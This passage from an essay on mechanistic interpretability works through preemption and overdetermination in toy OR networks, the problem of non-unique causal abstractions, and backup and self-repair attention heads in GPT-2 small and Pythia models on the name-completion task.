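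The two OR networks show how the score behaves. Take an algorithm with preemption in it:

- *X*₁ = *A*
- *X*₂ = *B* and not *X*₁
- *Y* = *X*₁ or *X*₂

Suppose we match *X*₁ with *h*₁ and *X*₂ with *h*₂. There are four inputs to run and four to copy from, so each variable allows 16 swaps. The preempting network agrees with the algorithm on all 32 swaps, and the symmetric network agrees on 30. The symmetric network disagrees only when we copy *h*₂ from (1,1) into a run where *A* is 0, because the copied value is 1 and the algorithm predicts 0. The wrong algorithm therefore scores 94% on the symmetric network, and a researcher with a cutoff of 90% would accept it, even though the two failures matter far more than the average.

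A perfect score also doesn't single out one algorithm. A coarser algorithm has a single internal variable, *M* = *A* or *B*, which the output copies. If we match *M* with both hidden units together, this algorithm passes every swap in both networks because it describes both correctly. It has no variable for the step in which the networks differ, and on this description the cause is {*A*, *B*}.

### Alignment maps without limits

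Geiger and colleagues let the analyst recode a network's variables before matching them, as long as the recoding is reversible. They call this a translation, and their two circuits that compare pairs of inputs show how much it can change. In the second circuit, the output copies a variable that holds the whole answer. That variable and the first comparison together determine the second comparison. Replacing the whole-answer variable with one that records whether the first comparison agrees with the whole answer turns the second circuit into the first. But setting the first comparison in the translated circuit means fixing one variable of the original and also rewiring another.

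Sutter and colleagues prove how far this freedom goes. An alignment map is a reversible recoding of each layer's activations. If the map can be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network, under five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
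- the layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues showed that these maps can be learned in practice. They trained flexible maps between a simple algorithm and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights. On a smaller equality task, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% on untrained networks.

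The OR networks give a small example of this result that needs only a linear map. We describe the symmetric network with the variables *h*₁ and *d*, and compare it with a version of the preempting algorithm in which *A* switches off *X*₂ directly. *X*₁ corresponds to *h*₁, and *X*₂ is 1 exactly when *d* is 1, which happens only at (0,1). If an output of at least 0.5 counts as a refusal, every swap of either variable, or of both, gives the decision the algorithm predicts. By this test, the symmetric network exactly implements preemption, even though no part of it switches off another. An analyst who allowed only rotations would exclude this map, because it is not a rotation.

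The reverse recoding, from the preempting network to the symmetric algorithm, is impossible because the network gives the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) the same hidden values, *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0. The symmetric algorithm needs a variable that is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, and no recoding of identical hidden values can supply it. This argument requires the network to erase *B* completely on these inputs. If *w* were 0.99, *h*₂ would be 0.01 at (1,1), all four inputs would have different hidden values, and the second of the five conditions would hold. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random real numbers. They think trained transformers come close to doing so too.

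The theorem is an argument against allowing unlimited maps, but hardly against causal abstraction as people practise it. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and when they tested a learned map on sentences with names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. Linear maps also tracked the 410-million-parameter model's actual skill much more closely during training, though they admit they cannot turn this into a formal reason to prefer linear maps. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map, although small recurrent networks do contain such variables. It seems reasonable to require that a map be simple and work on new inputs, but neither requirement excludes *u* and *v*, which are very simple variables.

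### Two inputs that are always equal

Even a simple mapping between models can identify the wrong cause when the inputs are restricted. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that always have the same value, only one of which affects the output. The post then proposes a simpler model with a single input and maps that input to the one that has no effect. The simpler model is a valid abstraction on the usual definition, because every intervention on its intermediate variable has a counterpart with the same effect. But it suggests that the idle input produces the output, and it makes false predictions once the two inputs can differ.

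One reply was that this is unsurprising. For any abstraction, one can build a network that fits it on all the original inputs and violates it on one more, so every causal model needs assumptions about which inputs occur. The post's author agreed, but thought this missed the point that the abstraction misdescribes how the model works even on inputs where the abstraction's predictions are right.

Another commenter suggested attaching a condition to the explanation, in this case that the two inputs are equal. Explanations that hold only on typical inputs are useful, and a network may rely on a shortcut that fails only on contrived examples. The author replied that the condition would guarantee correct predictions but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

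The author seems right about that. To find out which input causes the output, an analyst has to change one and hold the other fixed, which creates a combination that never occurs in use. The freezing test also reveals the preemption by putting the network in a state (*A* = 0, *B* = 1, *h*₂ = 0) that no input produces. An analyst who refuses on principle to consider such states gives up the evidence that would settle both cases.

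### How many descriptions fit one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measures the problem in a network small enough for its circuits to be listed and tested individually. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They tested each circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

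Next, they tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A reading divides a neuron's activations into a range that counts as 0 and one that counts as 1, and it must be consistent with the readings of the neurons that feed it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543. The symmetric OR network is ambiguous in the same way. Its sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it computes "*A* or *B*" if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and "*A* and *B*" if the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

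They also started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This count includes only matches that could not be extended to cover more activations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median count of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this number levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

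These are toy networks, and many of the explanations may differ in unimportant ways. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several explanations are harmless if each supports accurate prediction and control. That view is sensible for someone who wants to steer a network, but it doesn't help someone who asks whether Alice's credit record contributed to a decision, because two explanations can predict the same decisions and imply different answers to her question. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not identify a single explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation.

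### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that some of this variety is superficial. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. The researchers grouped the tokens (words or pieces of words) into bands by how common they were. The circuits for different bands had different connections, but connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

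To check whether the tests were too weak to detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

The level of description also mattered here. A common way to evaluate a circuit is to keep every outgoing connection of each of its components. Keeping only the connections the search had selected lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping every connection had made incomplete circuits look faithful and hidden how many different sets of connections do the same job.

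Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing variables by testing whether two networks work the same way without specifying what that way is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then compare internal activations. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles the network it was made from.

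They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different algorithms that all began by sorting the list scored 0.43 on average, and sorting algorithms compared with counting algorithms scored 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other, Pythia models scored 0.92, and comparisons between the two families scored 0.13, consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

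The method measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other, so it treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ the same as *u* and *v*. No linear transformation turns the symmetric OR network's hidden values into the preempting OR network's, because one that mapped (1,0) and (0,1) correctly would send (1,1) to (1,1), where the preempting network has (1,0). The comparison would therefore register a difference whichever of these variables the analyst used. It would not show that the difference is preemption unless the analyst already understood one of the networks well.

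### Antidotes and defaults

Agreeing on the variables and equations may not settle the verdict. The cases of the arsonist's match and the bodyguard's useless antidote have the same equations, but different verdicts seem right. The philosophers Hall and Hitchcock each drew attention to such pairs in 2007, and the difficulty is now called the problem of isomorphism.

The most popular repair, which Halpern proposed in 2008, is to rank situations by how normal they are. Halpern and Hitchcock develop it further in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), where "normal" covers statistical frequency, moral and legal rules, and the way a heart or an engine is supposed to work. Experiments show that people do reason like this, since they are more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a rule.

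The ranking works well in one of Halpern's examples. A hospital has 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to Billy and forgets to treat him. Billy would have recovered if any of the 100 had treated him, so the plain definition counts every doctor's neglect as a cause of his illness. The ranking gives higher numbers to stranger situations. The actual situation, where no doctor treats Billy, has rank 2. The situation where the assigned doctor treats him has rank 1, which is more normal, so that doctor's neglect still counts as a cause. The situation where some other doctor treats him has rank 3, which is stranger than what happened, so the neglect of the other 99 doesn't count.

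In the poison example, Halpern suggests rank 0 for coffee with nothing added, rank 1 for coffee with either poison or antidote, and rank 2 for coffee with both. Antidote without poison, which is what happened, therefore has rank 1. So does poison without antidote, the situation that would make the bodyguard a cause. Halpern's rule admits situations of equal rank, so under this ranking the bodyguard is a cause of the victim's survival. The intended verdict, that the bodyguard is not a cause, requires poisoning to rank as stranger than adding an antidote. That is plausible, but it means a small change to ranks that nobody measured reverses the verdict.

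Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) raise this kind of objection in *Cause without Default*. According to Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, they regard defaults as close to a free parameter that lets theorists get the result they want. They also argue that people's sensitivity to rules biases how they apply the concept of cause and is not part of the concept itself. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) adds that normality seems partly subjective, while what caused what does not. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that causation is then partly subjective. In their view, the equations are objective once the variables are fixed, and people search for "the" cause to assign responsibility, where norms belong.

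Blanchard and Schaffer would correct the model instead. If flowers die because nobody watered them, we blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, who could also have watered them. They would leave the Queen out of the model, because nobody takes the possibility of her watering the flowers seriously. Fischer replies that deciding which possibilities to take seriously is a judgement about what is normal. Moving that judgement into the choice of variables only makes it harder to see. An explicit list of defaults at least lets two people find out whether they disagree about the facts or about the norms.

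McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* offers a more objective rule, which is to include any variable that partly mediates between two others, carrying some but not all of the effect. In the coffee story, a natural candidate is whether the antidote neutralises any poison. Its actual value is 0, since there was no poison to neutralise. If it is held at 0 and poison is added, the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, without any ranking, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

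This is the same manoeuvre as freezing *h*₂. In the preempting network, *h*₁ affects the output both directly and through *h*₂, so *h*₂ is a partial mediator and stays in the model under McDonald's rule. This is a principled reason to reject the merged variable *H*. The rule is less useful against *u* and *v*, because neither mediates the other's effect on the output. An analyst can use it to decide which variables to add to a model, but not which to start with.

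### Whether a network has defaults

Halpern and Hitchcock's category of proper functioning does not fit a network well, even though a network is a machine. An engine has a designer who knows what each part is for, but training adjusts a network's weights until the outputs are right, without anyone deciding what *h*₂ ought to do.

Two plausible defaults lead to opposite verdicts about Alice. Suppose that "off" is the normal state of a unit. The situation that shows *A* to be a cause has *A*, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *o* all at 0. It has fewer active units than the original run, so it is normal enough to count. *A* therefore remains the sole cause. Suppose instead that a unit is normal when it satisfies its own equation. In the same situation *h*₂, frozen at 0, violates its equation, so the situation is abnormal and *A* is no longer a cause by itself. If applicants with input (0,0) are common enough,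 the cause becomes {*A*, *B*}, as in the symmetric network.

Researchers who ablate components make a similar choice, usually without describing it as one. Replacing an activation with zero treats "off" as the baseline. Replacing it with an average treats the typical value as the baseline, and that value depends on which inputs were averaged. Unlike the poisoned coffee example, the training data supply frequencies that researchers can count. These frequencies can contradict the assumption that units are normally off, as they do for the twelve neurons that Yavuz found to be always active.

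## Backup components in language models

Preemption and symmetric overdetermination can both occur in a network with hand-chosen weights. Whether training produces either is an empirical question, which researchers have studied most closely in GPT-2 small, on the task of finishing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary".

### The name task and its heads

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the margin on this task is Mary's score minus John's. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each word, a head assigns weights to that word and the earlier ones, collects information mainly from those with high weights, and adds the result to a running total that all later layers take as input. After a rescaling step called normalisation, the running total at the last word determines the scores. Each head's direct contribution is therefore the amount its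 own addition changes the margin, excluding any effect on later heads.

*Interpretability in the Wild* traces the task to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

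The researchers knocked out all three name movers to check whether they had missed any others. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now contributed more, and the researchers called the eight largest contributors without another known role "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly followed John. After the knockout, the negative name movers also counted less against Mary, and one began to count in her favour.

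### The Hydra effect and self-repair

The researchers who discovered the backups suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They tested it on factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

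The paper uses two toy formulas to distinguish self-repair from erasure. In both, the output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally has the value *u* and *f* is a later component. In self-repair, *f* is 0 while *x* has its normal value and *u* otherwise, so *y* is always *u*. In erasure, *f* = −*x*, so *y* is always 0. Ablating *x* leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only self-repair is preemption, because *f* contributes nothing while *x* has its normal value and replaces it when it is ablated. In erasure, *f* cancels *x* and could not have produced the output on its own. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate, and suggested using Halpern's theory of actual causation to decide.

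Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the score minus the score's actual fall. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete. For the same head it varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that ablation improved the prediction. They thought it unlikely that a single clear mechanism explains self-repair.

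Rushing and Nanda attribute part of self-repair, possibly 30%, to normalisation, which divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves every remaining contribution larger. This effect is not a backup, because no component takes over for the missing head.

The variation between words makes it hard to tell what caused a particular decision. Nearly all the figures in this literature are averages, and an average repair of 70% could mean full repair on some prompts and none on others.

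### Eleven heads that protect one another

Gong and colleagues returned to the name task in GPT-2 small and set heads to zero one at a time and in groups. The average margin on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects of removing individual heads roughly add up. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone, so each group compensates for the loss of the other. About half of the margin remains even with both groups removed, so these eleven heads are only part of the mechanism.

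Their score for finding backups is how much a head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. They measure each effect by how far the ablation shifts the model's whole distribution over next words. They judge the resulting ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their score had a ROC-AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed from the intact model.

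The result depends on removing the three name movers specifically. From 5,000 random trios of heads, the researchers picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the disturbance they caused. When they removed those trios instead, the score averaged about 0.40. Even with the name movers removed, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, because the backups were ranked against 133 other heads.

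The intact model can reveal more than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to Mary's name gave 0.96. The first ranking compares each head with the name movers, and the second relies on knowing what a name mover does. Gong and colleagues prove only that measurements made on one unit at a time can fail.

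### How a backup can look irrelevant

The proof that a dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in activation, slope and ablation effect needs only a small example. Let *q* be 1 while the main component works and 0 once it has gone. A backup *b* and an irrelevant unit *n* both have activation 1, and the output is

*q* + (1 − *q*)·*b*

While *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever *b* is, ablating *b* changes nothing, and the output's slope with respect to *b* is 1 − *q*, which is 0. The unit *n* gives the same three results because it does not appear in the formula. Once *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, so ablating *b* destroys the output, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

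When *q* and *b* are each 0 or 1, the formula is equivalent to "*q* or *b*", so the example fits both preemption and symmetric overdetermination. In a causal model with only *q*, *b* and the output, *q* and *b* are a joint cause. If the model also has a variable for the product (1 − *q*)·*b*, holding that variable at 0, its value in the intact run, makes *q* a cause by itself.

### Freezing the backups

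Gong and colleagues also froze the eight documented backups at their original outputs after removing the name movers. This has the form of the causal test for preemption, with the name movers in place of *h*₁ and the backups in place of *h*₂. With the backups free to respond, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the backups lowered it by a further 0.57. If the backups had already been contributing fully before the removal, freezing them would not have lowered the margin further.

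The match with the OR network is imperfect because the backups, unlike *h*₂, were already active before the removal. Their direct contributions totaled 0.57 in the intact model (the same figure by coincidence) and rose to 1.68 after the removal. The model still preferred Mary on average with the backups frozen, so this experiment alone does not show that the name movers caused the choice of Mary.

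The direct contributions give an estimate of what a fuller freeze would do. The name movers contributed 2.52 in total, so removing them while holding every other contribution and the normalisation fixed would have cut the margin from 2.57 to about 0.05, leaving the two names almost level. Removing only the backups on the same terms would have left a margin of about 2.0. By this estimate, the name movers contributed most to the margin and the backups contributed a little, with about two-thirds of the backups' eventual contribution held back. This resembles the OR network with the weight *w* somewhere between 0 and 1, which is partial preemption.

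But the backups account for only about half of the compensation. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads, which had initially counted against "Mary", rose from −0.77 to +0.39. That change of 1.16 slightly exceeds the backups' 1.11.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve tests covering four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared their score with the repair that freezing revealed. The two agreed in direction in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the highest-scoring heads alongside the main ones did more damage than removing random heads. None of those models has a documented list of backups to check against.

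### Compensation as a standing opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose the kind of single explanation that Rushing and Nanda doubted. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that an ablation removes this opposition rather than causing another component to take over.

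To test this, they needed to weaken the main signal by degrees. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. If *m* is the midpoint of a component's two activations and Δ is its partner-prompt activation minus its own, then setting the component to a value *v* gives it the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the component's own value, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint between the two, which carries no information about which statement is true.

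Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(1 − 5) = −1.5, which overshoots a complete reversal. On the false statement, the same ablation gives +1.5, which strengthens the original signal. Zeroing the neuron therefore has opposite effects on the two prompts, although both results might be described as "the model without it". Replacing the activation with an average gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 on a particular pair.

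The main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried a little over half of the effect. The researchers set the core to a chosen dose. They then gave a later component the value it takes on the partner prompt under the mirrored dose, and recorded how much of the margin this removed. That amount is the component's contribution. Between doses of −1 and +1, it roughly followed a straight line:

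contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. One Gemma neuron has an average constant of −0.22 and a slope of −0.73. It lowers the margin by about 0.94 at full dose and by 0.22 at dose 0, and raises it by about 0.51 when the core's signal is reversed.

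Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights link them to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

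They repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These were five backups, the third name mover, and one of the negative name movers (head 7 of layer 10), whose slope was seven times the next largest. Two of the eight documented backups are not among the ten because they are in the same layer as the core. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these two cannot respond to the loss of any name mover, and only normalisation can change what they contribute.

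The law does not hold beyond a dose of −1, where the responses flatten. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two intermediate doses to within about 9% of each component's range, but a curve through the same three points predicted them better, so the data support a smooth response but not specifically a linear one. In GPT-2 small, the count of seven passing heads depends on the analysis. With a different reference convention, all ten heads pass. If the fit leaves out the unaltered run, two heads that the core can reach stop passing and one that it cannot reach starts to pass. Both tasks involve a single answer word, so the law is untested on longer text.

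### Backups and brakes

A backup that switches on when the main component fails should stay quiet until most of the signal has gone, whereas a standing opposition should relax steadily as the signal weakens. Data from Gong and colleagues favour the second account. When they scaled down the name movers by a quarter at a time, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0% over its starting value.

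A steady response is not evidence against preemption, however. In the preempting OR network with *B* = 1, *h*₂ equals 1 − *h*₁ as *h*₁ falls from 1 to 0. This is a straight line with a slope of −1, so *h*₂ looks just like a counterweight. A backup can be identified by where its response starts and ends. It goes from giving the outcome little or no support to giving it real support, whereas a component that may be called a brake goes from opposing the outcome to doing nothing.

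A backup that turns on when the main component is removed is easily confused with a brake that turns off, as two toy sums show. In both, the main component adds 2 to the margin. The first sum also has a backup, which adds 0 while the main component is present and 1 after it is removed. The second has a brake, which subtracts 1 while the main component is present and 0 after it is removed, and a third component that always adds 1. In both sums, removing the main component lowers the margin from 2 to 1.

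| Experiment | Margin with a backup | Margin with a brake |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| remove the main component, recompute the rest | 1 | 1 |
| remove the main component, freeze the backup or brake | 0 | 0 |
| remove the main component, zero the backup or brake | 0 | **1** |

Freezing a component does not show whether it is a backup or a brake, because freezing prevents a backup from adding support and a brake from easing off. Zeroing the component does distinguish them, because it removes the backup's support, whereas the brake had already stopped acting. A test for preemption therefore needs zeroing as well as freezing. In GPT-2 small, freezing eight heads chosen by a standard attribution score, none of them documented backups, reduced performance by 1.36, more than twice the reduction from freezing the real backups.

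The eight documented heads pass the extra test as a group, because zeroing them after the name movers are removed lowers the margin by another 1.02. The Gemma neuron opposes the core, so it helps only once the core has been reversed. At dose 0 it still counts against the right answer. The constant is also negative for the examples that Ahmad and colleagues feature from the other three models.

A component that acts as a brake is a case of neither preemption nor overdetermination. It could not have produced the outcome, so nothing preempted it, and it did not help produce the outcome. The main component is an ordinary cause, and ablating it understates its contribution.

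"Standing opposition" thus covers two situations. The negative name mover pushes against Mary. The backup name movers also have negative slopes, but their combined direct contribution is positive, so as a group they support Mary less when the name movers are strong, which is partial preemption. Each account seems right about some of GPT-2 small's heads.

The two studies conflict over head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names instead, measured the total effect, and found no reliable slope for the head. The head may be responding to the damage from zeroing rather than to the loss of Mary's name.

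The two groups also differ on what one can learn without an ablation. In the four larger models, components whose input weights lined up better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73). This doesn't contradict the proof about dormant backups, because the alignment measure compares each component with the core.

### Removing heads one by one

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured backups and brakes separately. Their subject is compression, which makes models cheaper to run by storing weights less precisely or deleting parts. They wanted to know why it does more harm in larger models, and used the name task to find out. For any damage to the heads that retrieve the name, they split the result as follows:

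harm to the margin = direct contribution lost − braking released − growth elsewhere − effect of normalisation

Copy-suppression heads act as brakes by lowering the score of a word the model is about to predict. "Growth elsewhere" is the net change across all the remaining heads and MLP layers, so increases and decreases can cancel out.

In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed the ten strongest retrieval heads one after another. As the retrieval signal shrank, the other components contributed more and the braking weakened, almost disappearing by the tenth head. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, produced compensation of 0.97. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions elsewhere, 0.32 from weaker braking, and the rest from normalisation. As the researchers removed more heads, the lost contributions eventually exceeded the entire original margin, but the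 model still favoured the right name on average.

The mixture varies between models, even within the Pythia family, whose members all trained on the same data in the same order. These three results come from ablations of similar strength:

| Model | Contribution lost | Braking released | Growth of other heads | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
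| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

Negative harm means that the margin grew. The smallest model recovers mainly because components that lower the margin do so less, and the 1-billion-parameter model recovers mainly through other heads. The largest model recovers only about a third of the loss. Some of its heads do compensate, since holding 34 responding heads at their original outputs increased the harm by 0.30. Even so, findings about backups in GPT-2 small are a poor guide to how much a large model will compensate.

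In Pythia-1B, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response that the researchers used to select backups. Holding this head at its original output hardly mattered, and the harm stayed negative at −0.13. Holding the copy-suppression heads as well raised the harm to 0.82, slightly more than the contribution lost. These heads had not eased their suppression while the backup was free to respond, but once it was held, they eased it enough to reduce the harm by about 0.94. A plausible reason is that the backup restores the signal to which the copy-suppression heads respond. If so, the backup's compensation preempts theirs.

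Gupta and colleagues also cut only the connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed less, as expected if they read the retrieved name directly. The backup heads barely changed, although they had responded when the retrieval heads were fully ablated. In the preempting OR network, by contrast, cutting the connection from *h*₁ to *h*₂ alone switches *h*₂ on. If the retrieval heads inhibit the Pythia backup heads, they must do so indirectly. The backup heads could instead be reacting to some other disturbance that full ablation causes. So the case for preemption in these models is weaker than the freezing results alone suggest.

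### Whether symmetric overdetermination occurs

There is less evidence for symmetric overdetermination. Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in 2024, and the OR gates that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small come closest. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses a hypothetical example of two identical circuits joined by an OR to show how a circuit analysis can be incomplete. It adds in a footnote that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, though parts that do different things on other tasks may look redundant on one narrow task.

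Another reason to expect few cases is that each head adds to a running total, with no cap like the one in the OR networks. If two heads each add 1 to the margin, removing either one with everything else frozen lowers the margin by 1, so both clearly mattered.

The answer changes if the outcome is the word the model picks rather than the margin, because the model picks Mary whether she leads by a little or a lot. Suppose the three name movers contributed equally to their total of 2.52, about 0.84 each. With everything else frozen, removing one would leave a margin of 1.73, removing two would leave 0.89, and removing all three would leave the names nearly tied. Any one of them would keep Mary ahead. Two of the three are in the same layer, so neither could have blocked the other. On a prompt where removing all three would make the model pick John, they symmetrically overdetermine the choice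 of Mary, even though their contributions to the margin add.

The name movers and the backups are not related in that way. On the average prompt, the backups were not sufficient at their original strength, because 0.57 could not have offset the −0.77 from the remaining heads.

Overdetermined choices may well be common, because a confident answer can lose some support and still win, and many attention heads contribute to it. Showing that a choice is overdetermined would require ablating the components separately and together on a single prompt, with all other components frozen. The averages in these studies cannot replace that test.
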